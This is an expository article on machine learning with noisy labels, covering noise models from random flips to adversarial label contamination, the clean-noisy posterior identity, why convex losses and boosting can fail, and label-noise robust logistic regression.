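# Learning with noisy labels: importance reweighting, robust classification and label-contamination attacks

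## Wrong labels and the models used to describe them

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail. In supervised learning, a program builds a classifier from a training set of inputs that already have labels. Some of those labels are usually wrong. A person may have misread the email, software may have guessed, or an attacker may have changed the label to make the filter fail. Learning with noisy labels is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train a good classifier on such a training set.

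Most of the theory covers two classes, positive (+1) and negative (−1). Each example has an input x, usually a list of numbers describing an item such as an email or image, and a clean label Y, which is its true class. The training set records an observed label Ŷ, which may differ from Y. The learning algorithm receives x and Ŷ but never Y.

### Classifiers, losses and risk

A classifier typically computes a score f(x) and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The 0-1 loss equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of f is its expected loss over the distribution that produces the examples, so under the 0-1 loss the risk is just the probability of a mistake on a fresh example:

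R(f) = P(sign f(X) ≠ Y)

The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible risk. It predicts +1 exactly when the clean posterior P(Y=+1|x), the probability that an input x is truly positive, exceeds 1/2.

In practice the distribution is unknown, so the learning algorithm minimises the empirical risk, the average loss over the n training examples, within a chosen family of classifiers. With enough examples and a family that is not too rich, the empirical risk is close to the true risk for every classifier in the family at once. With noisy labels, however, the empirical risk converges to the expected disagreement with the noisy label Ŷ rather than with the true label Y.

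There is also a computational problem. The 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 as the score crosses zero, and minimising it over a sample is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Practitioners minimise a surrogate loss instead. Write m = y·f(x) for the margin, which is positive when the prediction matches the label y. Two common surrogates are

- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines use;
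- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which logistic regression uses.

A confident correct score (m = 2) gives a hinge loss of 0 and a logistic loss of about 0.13. An equally confident wrong score (m = −2) gives 3 and about 2.13. Both functions are convex in the score, which makes them much easier to minimise, and both are classification-calibrated. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, defines this term to mean that a bound on how far a classifier's surrogate risk exceeds the minimum also bounds how far its 0-1 risk exceeds the minimum.

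### Where wrong labels come from

Many of the labels in large datasets come from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace. ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is a standard test for image classifiers, and most researchers still use its original 2012 labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in its validation set with annotators they trained themselves. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. They attribute the poor quality largely to minimally trained crowd workers.

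Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had earlier found errors in about 6% of the same images, roughly half the later estimate. Much of the gap probably arises because human checkers looked at only the 5,440 images that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. They confirmed 2,916 of these as errors. Across ten popular datasets, Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% for QuickDraw (sketches).

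Volkov and colleagues also found that a third of the ImageNet images show objects from more than one class. For those images, the single clean label that the theory assumes doesn't really exist, and the error rate depends partly on which labels the checker accepts.

Spam filters get many of their labels from users who press a "report spam" button, and the system treats every unreported message as legitimate. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite error rates of 3% to 7% for people who classify messages on request, and suspect that labels from the button may be less accurate. They also compared labels from web users with careful reference labels on 80,476 emails. The users marked 3,596 of 34,208 legitimate messages as spam (10.5%) and 1,939 of 46,268 spam messages as legitimate (4.2%).

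Software now does a lot of labelling too, and it makes many mistakes. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) covers the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in text. On OntoNotes, a standard collection, labels from language models had F1 scores between 60.7 and 70.8, where 100 would mean that the model had found every name and marked nothing else. On another collection, changing the prompt substantially changed the kinds of error the model made.

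Models can also be used to look for wrong labels in existing datasets, but the labels they flag may be correct. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a language model flagged every label that it contradicted with more than 91% confidence. It flagged 22% of the labels in a dataset for detecting phishing (emails that imitate a trusted sender in order to steal information or money), 17% in a spam dataset built on emails from the company Enron, and about 1% in a third dataset, SpamAssassin. No human checked the flagged labels. When Northcutt and colleagues had people check the labels flagged by their own, different algorithm, only 51% were wrong, so the 22% and 17% could be large overestimates of how many labels are wrong.

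### Noise models, from coin flips to an adversary

A noise model is an assumption about how Ŷ comes to differ from Y. The mildest is symmetric noise, which Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. This model flips each true label with the same probability ρ, independently of the others, and no adversary chooses which labels to flip. Angluin and Laird give the example of a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of luggage searches. Occasionally a search misses a stash, or turns up contraband that somebody else hid in an honest traveller's bag.

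Angluin and Laird require ρ to be below 1/2, and a short calculation shows why. Take a rule that is wrong about the clean label with probability d. It disagrees with the observed label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The total probability is

d(1 − ρ) + (1 − d)ρ = ρ + d(1 − 2ρ)

As long as ρ < 1/2, a perfect rule (d = 0) still disagrees with the data least often. Its advantage over a bad rule shrinks to zero as ρ rises to 1/2, so the learner needs more examples the closer ρ gets to 1/2.

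Class-conditional noise allows a different coin for each class. The model has two flip rates:

ρ₊₁ = P(Ŷ=−1 | Y=+1) and ρ₋₁ = P(Ŷ=+1 | Y=−1)

If spam is the positive class, the emails of Cormack and Kołcz have ρ₊₁ = 0.042 and ρ₋₁ = 0.105. A "report spam" button could make the two rates much more unequal, because people delete a lot of spam without reporting it (high ρ₊₁) and probably report few messages they wanted (low ρ₋₁). The flips are still random, and their rate depends only on the example's true class.

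Natarajan and colleagues introduce noisy labels as the work of an adversary who has deliberately corrupted them. But in the model they analyse, labels flip independently at two fixed rates, so the adversary cannot choose which examples to corrupt.

Under instance-dependent noise, the flip rate ρ_Y(x) varies with the input as well as the class. Cheng, Liu and colleagues argue in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) that this is more realistic, since people are more likely to mislabel an input that is of poor quality or has misleading content. The flips are still random, but their rates follow a pattern that the learner doesn't know.

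For each message in their spam data, Cormack and Kołcz kept two labels that web users had supplied separately. If errors depended on the class alone and the two labels were otherwise independent, both labels would be wrong on roughly 460 messages. Both disagreed with the reference label on 1,467. Mistakes in the reference labels explain some of the excess, because they make two correct users look wrong, but Cormack and Kołcz thought such mistakes affected only around 0.5% of messages, or about 400. The rest of the excess suggests that some emails are much easier to mislabel than others. Cormack and Kołcz also describe an earlier experiment by Sculley and Cormack, in which natural labelling errors hurt spam filters more than artificial random flips did.

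The remaining models add an adversary. In the malicious noise model, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, chance still determines which examples the adversary controls, each with probability η and independently of the rest. The adversary can replace both the input and the label of these examples with anything. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume a worst-case adversary that has unlimited computing power and knows the entire history of the learning algorithm's computation.

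*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares malicious noise with "nasty" noise, in which the adversary is stronger. A nasty adversary reads the whole clean sample and then selects which examples to corrupt, with only their number (about ηn of n) left to chance. Label contamination, in which an attacker chooses which labels to flip, resembles nasty noise because the attacker selects the examples. However, this attacker can change only the labels and usually has a fixed budget of flips, which it uses where they do the most damage.

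These differences strongly affect how accurate a learner can be. With symmetric noise at any rate safely below 1/2, many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy, given enough data. Against an adversary, more data doesn't help past a certain point. Blanc and colleagues cite known results that, for deterministic classifiers, the best error any algorithm can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, or about 11% and 20% when η = 10%. Both limits assume an adversary who can rewrite inputs, so one who can only flip labels may do less harm.

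Their own results show that, for algorithms that run in reasonable time, how much the power to select examples adds depends on whether the algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs. If it must, the power adds little, because a class of rules that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with a somewhat larger error. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some learning problems have an efficient algorithm that tolerates malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient algorithm that tolerates nasty noise at even a hundredth of that rate.

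### From the clean posterior to the noisy posterior

Class-conditional noise is the model behind most of the correction methods, because it ties the observed labels to the clean ones by a simple equation. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, derive it as follows. An observed positive is either a true positive that kept its label or a true negative that lost it, so

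P(Ŷ=+1|x) = P(Ŷ=+1|Y=+1, x)·P(Y=+1|x) + P(Ŷ=+1|Y=−1, x)·P(Y=−1|x)

Under class-conditional noise, x has no influence on the flip once the true class is known. The two conditional probabilities are therefore constants, 1 − ρ₊₁ and ρ₋₁:

P(Ŷ=+1|x) = (1 − ρ₊₁)·P(Y=+1|x) + ρ₋₁·(1 − P(Y=+1|x))

Collecting terms gives the identity:

**P(Ŷ=+1|x) = (1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)·P(Y=+1|x) + ρ₋₁**

The left side is the noisy posterior, which a learner can estimate from the training set. It is a linear function of the clean posterior, which is the target. With Cormack and Kołcz's flip rates for spam (ρ₊₁ = 0.042, ρ₋₁ = 0.105), the noisy posterior is 0.853·P(Y=+1|x) + 0.105. It is 0.105 for an email that is certainly legitimate and 0.958 for one that is certainly spam. For an email with even odds, it is about 0.53 rather than 0.5, which is why unequal flip rates can move a classifier's decision boundary.

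Anyone who knows the two flip rates can run the equation backwards:

P(Y=+1|x) = (P(Ŷ=+1|x) − ρ₋₁) / (1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)

This needs ρ₊₁ + ρ₋₁ to be below 1. If the sum equals 1, the slope of the line is zero and the noisy posterior is the same for every input, so the observed labels carry no information. If the sum exceeds 1, the slope is negative. The labels are still informative, but inputs that are more likely to be positive are less likely to have a positive label. This can't be detected from the observed data, because swapping the names of the two true classes gives the same observed distribution with flip rates that sum to less than 1. The condition therefore assumes that the labels are better than chance on balance. One rate can still exceed 1/2, for example when ρ₊₁ = 0.6 and ρ₋₁ = 0.1. For symmetric noise, the condition reduces to Angluin and Laird's ρ < 1/2.

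Flip rates that sum to nearly 1 also cause a practical problem, because the division magnifies any error in the estimated noisy posterior. An error of 0.01 becomes about 0.012 at the spam rates, but it would become 0.1 if the flip rates summed to 0.9.

With instance-dependent noise, the identity holds at each x separately, with ρ₊₁(x) and ρ₋₁(x) in place of the constants, but it is far less useful. A noisy posterior of 0.3 could come from an email that has a 30% chance of being spam and always gets the right label, or from one that is certainly legitimate and gets the wrong label 30% of the time. We can't distinguish these cases from the observed labels without a further assumption about the rates.

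### The transition matrix

A transition matrix collects the flip rates in one table, with a row for each true class and a column for each observed class:

| | Observed +1 | Observed −1 |
|---|---|---|
| **True +1** | 1 − ρ₊₁ | ρ₊₁ |
| **True −1** | ρ₋₁ | 1 − ρ₋₁ |

Each row of the matrix sums to 1. For the spam labels of Cormack and Kołcz, the top row is 0.958 and 0.042, and the bottom row is 0.105 and 0.895. The determinant is 1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁, which is also the slope in the identity.

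With K classes the matrix T has K rows and K columns, and the entry T_ij = P(Ŷ=j | Y=i) is the probability that an example of class i ends up with label j. The identity becomes

P(Ŷ=j|x) = Σᵢ T_ij · P(Y=i|x)

where the sum runs over all K true classes. To recover the clean posteriors, the learner needs T to be invertible, which in the two-class case means only that the flip rates don't sum to exactly 1. In the usual K-class version of symmetric noise, a label survives with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise moves to one of the other K − 1 classes with equal probability. Such a matrix stays invertible until ρ reaches (K − 1)/K, so with ten classes the correct label remains the most likely one at any flip rate below 90%.

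Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. Northcutt and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet annotator, who is more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. The general matrix can express this, but it requires K(K − 1) separate flip rates, which is 999,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k.

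## How label noise shifts a learned classifier

### Unequal flip rates move the threshold

A learner that ignores label noise estimates the noisy posterior and predicts +1 when that exceeds 1/2. By the identity in the last section, this happens when

(1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)·P(Y=+1|x) + ρ₋₁ > 1/2

Solving for the clean posterior gives the threshold that the learner really applies:

**P(Y=+1|x) > (1/2 − ρ₋₁) / (1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)**

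Suppose 30% of positives and 10% of negatives get the wrong label (ρ₊₁ = 0.3, ρ₋₁ = 0.1). The noisy posterior is then 0.6·P(Y=+1|x) + 0.1, so an input with even odds appears to have only a 40% chance of being positive. The noisy posterior doesn't reach 0.5 until the clean posterior reaches about 0.667. For every input with a clean posterior between 0.5 and 0.667, the classifier predicts negative although positive is more likely. At a clean posterior of 0.6, for example, it is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%. More data doesn't help, because the learner is converging on the wrong threshold.

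The table compares these flip rates with symmetric noise at 20%, which has the same slope of 0.6.

| Clean posterior | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noisy posterior, ρ₊₁ = 0.3, ρ₋₁ = 0.1** | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| **Noisy posterior, ρ₊₁ = ρ₋₁ = 0.2** | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The threshold always moves so that the classifier predicts the class with the higher flip rate less often. At Cormack and Kołcz's spam rates (0.042 and 0.105), the threshold falls slightly, to 0.463, so a filter would block some emails that are a little more likely to be legitimate than spam. But if users report fewer than half of the spam messages they receive, ρ₊₁ is above 1/2 and the noisy posterior stays below 1/2 for every email, so a filter that cuts at 1/2 would block nothing.

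How much this reduces accuracy depends on how many inputs have a clean posterior between the two thresholds. If the classes don't overlap, the clean posterior is always 0 or 1, so the noisy posterior takes just two values, as *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) points out. With the rates above, those values are 0.1 and 0.7, and a threshold of 0.5 still separates the classes perfectly.

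Class-conditional noise also preserves the ranking of inputs. Because the identity is a line with a positive slope, an input that is more likely to be positive also has a higher noisy posterior. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) concludes that a learner can get an optimal scoring function directly from the noisy labels, so the only difficulty is finding the right threshold. In the example, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 fully corrects the classifier. But this correction requires knowing the flip rates and having a model flexible enough to represent the noisy posterior.

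### Symmetric noise weakens the signal

When both flip rates equal ρ, the identity rearranges to

P(Ŷ=+1|x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)·(P(Y=+1|x) − 1/2)

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) notes that when labels in both classes flip with the same probability ρ below 1/2, the clean and noisy posteriors are on the same side of 1/2. The classification threshold therefore stays at 1/2, but the noise moves every posterior closer to it. At ρ = 0.4, an input with a 90% chance of being positive has a 58% chance of being labeled positive, and a learner needs many more examples to distinguish 58% from 50% than 90% from 50%.

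*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) measures this loss by the "relative signal strength" at each input. With two classes, this is the noisy posterior's distance from 1/2 divided by the clean posterior's distance from 1/2. It is zero if the two posteriors lie on opposite sides of 1/2. Under symmetric noise with flip rate ρ, it is 1 − 2ρ everywhere. In the example with unequal rates, it is 0.35 where the clean posterior is 0.9, and zero where the clean posterior is between 0.5 and 0.667.

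Suppose the strength exceeds κ on all but a fraction ε of inputs. Zhu and colleagues show that if a learner minimises its errors on the noisy labels, its expected excess risk (its risk above that of the Bayes classifier) is at most about ε + (1/κ)·√(V/n), where n is the number of examples and V measures the richness of the family of classifiers. Under symmetric noise at ρ = 0.4, κ is about 0.2, so the learner needs roughly 25 times as many examples to get the same guarantee as with clean labels.

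They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so in the worst case no method can do much better than ignoring the noise. However, the worst case includes noise that varies with the input in unknown ways. When the noise is class-conditional and its rates are known, shifting the threshold removes the ε term, so the bound doesn't justify ignoring the noise.

The upper bound depends on two assumptions that often fail in practice. The learner must minimise the 0-1 loss, which is usually too hard, and its family of classifiers must include the Bayes classifier for the noisy labels.

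### Why symmetric noise can still do harm

Most learners minimise a surrogate loss ψ(m) of the margin m. Under symmetric noise, a short calculation splits the noisy risk into two parts:

noisy risk of f = (1 − 2ρ)·(clean risk of f) + ρ·E[ψ(f(X)) + ψ(−f(X))]

The second part doesn't depend on the labels. For the 0-1 loss it always equals ρ, as in Angluin and Laird's formula, so the best classifier on clean labels is still the best on noisy labels.

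For the logistic loss, ψ(s) + ψ(−s) is about 1.39 at a score of 0, 2.25 at a score of 2 and 10 at a score of 10, so noise adds a penalty on confident scores. If the model can set each input's score separately, this penalty is harmless because it pulls scores toward zero without changing their sign. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves that any classification-calibrated loss tolerates symmetric noise when the family of functions is unrestricted.

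A linear classifier is much less flexible because its score is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Changing the weights to reduce a very large score at one input also changes the scores at other inputs, and some of these can cross zero.

### Which standard losses tolerate noise

Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call a loss noise-tolerant if minimising it on noisy labels gives a classifier with the same clean accuracy as minimising it on clean labels. They assume that every flip rate is below 1/2 and ignore sampling error. Their results are:

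- The 0-1 loss tolerates symmetric noise. It also tolerates noise that varies with the class or the input, provided that some classifier in the family makes no mistakes on the clean labels.
- The squared loss, (f(x) − y)², tolerates symmetric noise when the classifier is linear. The noise multiplies the best weights by 1 − 2ρ, which changes no signs. It doesn't tolerate noise that varies with the input.
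- The exponential, logistic and hinge losses don't tolerate even symmetric noise.

A single example on a line shows that label noise can shift the boundary under all three losses in the last group. The points 5 and 10 are negative and the point 11 is positive. With clean labels, each loss puts the boundary between 10 and 11. With 30% symmetric noise, the boundary moves to about 8.3 under the exponential loss, 9.9 under the logistic loss and 8 under the hinge loss, so the classifier gets the point 10 wrong. The shift comes from the point 5, which is far from the correct boundary and therefore incurs a large loss whenever its label flips. Moving the boundary toward it reduces that loss.

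Manwani and Sastry fixed the slope of the score for the exponential and logistic losses, so the learner could not reduce the penalty by shrinking all the scores together. They let the slope vary in their hinge loss example, and the hinge loss still failed.

They also tested linear classifiers on the Iris data, a set of flower measurements, after merging two of the three species to make two separable classes. The table gives the average accuracy on the clean labels over ten noisy copies of the training set.

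| Symmetric noise | 0-1 loss | Squared loss | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| 20% | 97.1% | 91.5% | 91.7% | 89.5% |
| 30% | 97.1% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 83.7% |

The pattern fits the theory, but it shows that a noise-tolerant loss isn't necessarily a good one. The squared loss barely got worse as noise increased, but it started six points behind the logistic loss and only matched it at 30% noise. The 0-1 loss did best under noise, but it was minimized with a slow random search that is practical for a small linear problem.

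### Four examples that defeat convex boosting

In these failures, the classifier mislabels one data point in three or loses a few percentage points of accuracy. *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2008) showed that label noise can do much more damage. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple base classifiers, adjusting one weight at a time to lower a loss. AdaBoost, the best-known version, uses the exponential loss e^(−m).

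The result covers every "convex potential", meaning a convex loss that has a continuous slope, never increases with the margin, slopes downward at m = 0 and approaches zero for large margins. The exponential and logistic losses qualify, but the hinge loss doesn't, because its slope is discontinuous at its corner.

The construction has two base classifiers, which simply return the coordinates x₁ and x₂. The vote is the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. There are four examples, all positive, and γ is a small positive number:

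- one "large margin" example at (1, 0);
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ);
- two "penalizers", both at (γ, −γ).

Any vote with w₁ > 0 and w₂ = 0 gets all four right, and with clean labels boosting finds a perfect classifier. When each label is flipped with probability 10%, the expected logistic loss would be lowest if every example had a score of ln 9, or about 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% chance of a positive label. With γ = 0.02 and w₂ = 0, a weight of w₁ = 2.2 gives the large margin example this score but gives the other three only 0.044.

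There are two ways to raise those scores. Increasing w₁ to 110 would bring them to 2.2, but the large margin example would then have a score of 110, and its loss would be 110 whenever its label flipped. Increasing w₂ is far cheaper, because it doesn't affect the large margin example. It raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers the score of each penalizer, so at first the total loss falls. The minimum lies at weights of about (2.45, 9.27), where the scores are

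- 2.45 for the large margin example,
- 0.98 for the puller, and
- −0.14 for each penalizer.

The classifier gets both penalizers wrong, so its accuracy is 1/2. Its average loss on the noisy labels is 0.561, whereas any weights that classify all four examples correctly have a loss of at least 0.574. The optimiser has found the weights that minimise the loss, and more data would produce the same classifier.

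Long and Servedio prove that for every convex potential and every noise rate strictly between 0 and 1/2, some value of γ produces this failure. The dataset depends on the loss and the noise rate, so this is a worst-case result. It doesn't imply that boosting drops to chance on ordinary data with a few wrong labels.

In the journal version, Long and Servedio (2010) also consider two common forms of regularisation (restraints on how closely a model fits its training data). Stopping early doesn't help, because rotating the four points can make the bad minimum reachable in the first step. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights to a value fixed in advance doesn't help either, and for this case they give a different dataset with an error as close to 1/2 as desired.

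A strong penalty on the squared weights helps against noise, according to van Rooyen and colleagues. The penalty pushes the solution toward a simple rule based on the difference between the average positive and average negative example, and symmetric noise only rescales that difference. But *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a separable dataset on which this rule has an error of 1/2 even with clean labels.

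All the labels in the four-point example are positive, so a classifier with a constant term could get everything right by always predicting +1, as van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Adding a negative example at −x for every positive example at x fixes this, because the constant term becomes useless by symmetry while the best weights stay the same.

Long and Servedio's experiments have this kind of symmetry. They generated 100 datasets, each with 4,000 examples from both classes and 21 yes-or-no features, and flipped 10% of the labels. A majority vote of the features matches every clean label, so it would disagree with only about 10% of the labels after flipping. After 100 rounds of boosting, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost (which uses the logistic loss) and 27% for MadaBoost, a variant with a gentler loss.

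### Is the loss to blame, or the linear model?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice*, attribute the failure to the linear model, whereas many later papers had concluded that noise defeats boosting with convex losses. They write: "Losses or algorithms are neither to blame." They start by noting that the noisy posterior on the four examples is 1 − ρ everywhere, which is above 1/2, so a learner that estimated it correctly would make no mistakes. The logistic loss rewards accurate probability estimates, yet minimising it gives a classifier no better than random guessing.

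They first show that the failure also occurs with losses that treat the two classes asymmetrically, so symmetry does not explain it. Asymmetric losses can even push the error above 1/2. They then design a boosting algorithm, ModaBoost, that follows Long and Servedio's general approach but can build several kinds of model. With linear separators, it fails on the four examples as before. With decision trees, which split the inputs into regions called leaves and make one prediction per leaf, it reaches the correct answer in a single step. It also succeeds with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the closest training examples.

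The single-step success is weaker evidence than the more general result for trees, because a tree with no splits predicts a constant, which is enough when every clean label is positive. In the general case, if a fraction p of the examples in a leaf are truly positive, symmetric noise at rate ρ < 1/2 changes the observed fraction to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p, which is on the same side of 1/2 as p. The leaf's prediction therefore does not change, whatever happens in the other leaves.

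This proof assumes that the learner sees the whole distribution. With real data, if a leaf contains three examples of the same true class, their majority label is wrong 21.6% of the time at a 30% flip rate. Richer models avoid the failure Long and Servedio describe but need more data, and the most flexible, such as large neural networks, can memorise individual wrong labels.

The two results are compatible. Long and Servedio show that a convex potential can fail at any noise rate when the model is a linear vote over fixed base classifiers, while Mansour and colleagues show that the same losses and boosting procedure can succeed with a different model. Long and Servedio had already explained in 2010 that their construction forces the learner to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, and that a learner free to use any function could avoid this choice.

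The failure comes from the combination of the loss and the linear separator, not from linear separators alone. Manwani and Sastry show that the 0-1 and squared losses tolerate symmetric noise with linear classifiers, and according to *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015), efficient algorithms with strong guarantees exist for this case. Mansour and colleagues largely accept this explanation in their 2022 preprint, *What killed the Convex Booster?* They warn against blaming the model by itself, and say that people who want to keep a linear classifier because it is simple and easy to interpret may have to change the loss, perhaps to a nonconvex one.

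## Logistic regression built to withstand bad data

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that also estimates probabilities. It models the clean posterior as

P(Y=+1|x) = σ(⟨w, x⟩), with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

where ⟨w, x⟩ is the classifier's score and w is its vector of weights. Training picks the weights that make the recorded labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the logistic loss. Researchers have made the method more robust in two main ways. One is to add the flip rates to the model, and the other is to limit how far any single example can move the weights.

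### How one bad point moves the fit

During training, each example pulls the weights in the direction y·x with strength σ(−m), the probability the model currently gives to the opposite label. A positive example with a score of 4 pulls with strength 0.018. If its label flips, the strength becomes 0.982, so it takes about 55 correct examples with the same x to balance one flipped label.

The strength can't exceed 1, but it multiplies the input, which can be any size. Suppose there is one feature and no constant term. Ten good examples have y·x = 1, and one bad example has y·x = −B. The best weight depends on B as follows:

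| B | Best weight | Effect on the ten good examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | All correct, with 91% confidence |
| 5 | 0.33 | All correct, with 58% confidence |
| 10 | 0 | No prediction either way |
| 20 | −0.05 | All wrong |

Flipping the label of an ordinary input (first row) does little harm, but a single extreme input (last row) reverses the classifier. With one feature, the best weight always has the same sign as the sum of y·x over the training set, so one large enough term determines that sign.

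*Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) calls the shrinking of the weights "implosion" and shows it with five and then ten outliers. Implosion is a particular problem for methods that drop features with small weights, because they may drop a feature that matters.

According to *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (2020), ordinary training that minimises the hinge or logistic loss often works surprisingly well in practice, even though learning a linear classifier is very hard in the worst case when an adversary flips labels.

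### Modelling the flips

Bootkrajang and Kabán (2012), in *Label-Noise Robust Logistic Regression and Its Applications*, treat the true label as a hidden variable. They put the logistic model into the identity that links the clean and noisy posteriors:

S₊(x) = P(Ŷ=+1|x) = (1 − ρ₊₁)·σ(⟨w, x⟩) + ρ₋₁·(1 − σ(⟨w, x⟩))

With S₋(x) = 1 − S₊(x), the log-likelihood of the training set is

**L(w, ρ₊₁, ρ₋₁) = Σ log S₊(xᵢ) + Σ log S₋(xᵢ)**

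where the first sum runs over the examples labelled +1 and the second over those labelled −1. Training maximises L over the weights and both flip rates. To classify a new input, the program ignores the flip rates and predicts +1 when σ(⟨w, x⟩) exceeds 1/2. If the estimated rates are right, this removes the threshold shift that unequal flip rates cause.

The flip rates also limit the effect of a label that strongly contradicts the model. If both rates are 0.1, S₊ is at least 0.1 whatever the score, so no example can have a loss above log 10, or about 2.3. For an example labelled positive with a score of −4, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the score falls from 0.98 in ordinary logistic regression to 0.12. At a score of −8, it falls from almost 1 to 0.003. The drawback is that the objective is no longer convex.

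Observed labels can't determine the flip rates without a further structural assumption, as *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) emphasises. Here the assumption is that the clean posterior is logistic, and other ways of obtaining the rates make different assumptions.

### Fitting weights and flip rates together

The algorithm starts from initial guesses and alternates between two steps.

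1. It holds the flip rates fixed and improves the weights by conjugate gradients, a standard method for optimising a smooth function.
2. It holds the weights fixed and updates the flip rates. For each example, let qᵢ be the probability that the example is truly positive, given both its input and its recorded label. The new rates are

ρ₊₁ = (sum of qᵢ over examples labelled −1) / (sum of qᵢ over all examples)

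ρ₋₁ = (sum of 1 − qᵢ over examples labelled +1) / (sum of 1 − qᵢ over all examples)

Take an email that has the label "legitimate", although the current weights give it a 95% chance of being spam. If the current rates are ρ₊₁ = 0.2 and ρ₋₁ = 0.1, then

q = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.81

In the update, this email counts as 0.81 of a mislabelled spam message and 0.19 of a correctly labelled legitimate one.

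Expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for models with hidden variables, leads to almost the same algorithm. EM computes every qᵢ and then re-estimates the weights and flip rates from them. Bootkrajang and Kabán show that substituting the calculation of qᵢ into the re-estimation step gives their own formula for the flip rates. Their algorithm always uses the newest weights, whereas EM uses those from the previous round. They expect this change to save some rounds.

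The EM version is easy to build from standard software because its weight step is ordinary logistic regression on a doubled training set, as Tibshirani (2013) shows in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*. Each example appears once as a positive with weight qᵢ and once as a negative with weight 1 − qᵢ.

Bootkrajang and Kabán prove that neither step of their algorithm lowers the likelihood, so the likelihood converges. However, the algorithm may stop at a local optimum, and where it stops depends on the initial guesses.

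### Tests of the flip model

Bootkrajang and Kabán first added artificial noise to three standard datasets, the two-class Boston and Liver and the three-class Iris. They used only unequal flip rates, because earlier theory had suggested that symmetric noise is fairly harmless. On all three datasets, their method had lower error overall than ordinary logistic regression and than Depuration, which cleans the data by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours. Their method also beat a support vector machine on the two-class datasets. Depuration tended to do well only when at least half the labels were wrong.

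They also tested their method on two datasets with real label errors. One contains the activity of 2,000 genes in 40 tumour and 22 normal colon samples, and biological evidence suggests that nine of the 62 labels are wrong. Over 1,000 random splits, with the nine suspect samples always in the training set, their method had an average test error of 2.08%, compared with 3.66% for ordinary logistic regression and 4.08% for a support vector machine.

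On the same dataset, the results depend on which local optimum the training reaches. Bootkrajang and Kabán trained on all 62 samples 20 times, each time from a random starting point, and different runs flagged different samples. Together the runs flagged eight of the nine suspects and nothing else, but the run with the best objective value flagged only seven.

The other dataset had 1,040 pictures from a search engine, half from the query "bike" and half from "not bike". A hand count found 183 wrong labels. The flip model cut the error from 18.09% to 15.67%. In *Supervised learning with random labelling errors*, Bootkrajang (2013) later added a kernel version, which can learn curved boundaries, and combined several robust classifiers into an ensemble.

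### A shift for each example

Two flip rates for the whole dataset are a coarse description of its errors. Tibshirani and Manning (2014), in a shorter paper also called *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, instead give every training example its own number sᵢ, which moves that example's score:

P(Ŷ=+1|xᵢ) = σ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + sᵢ)

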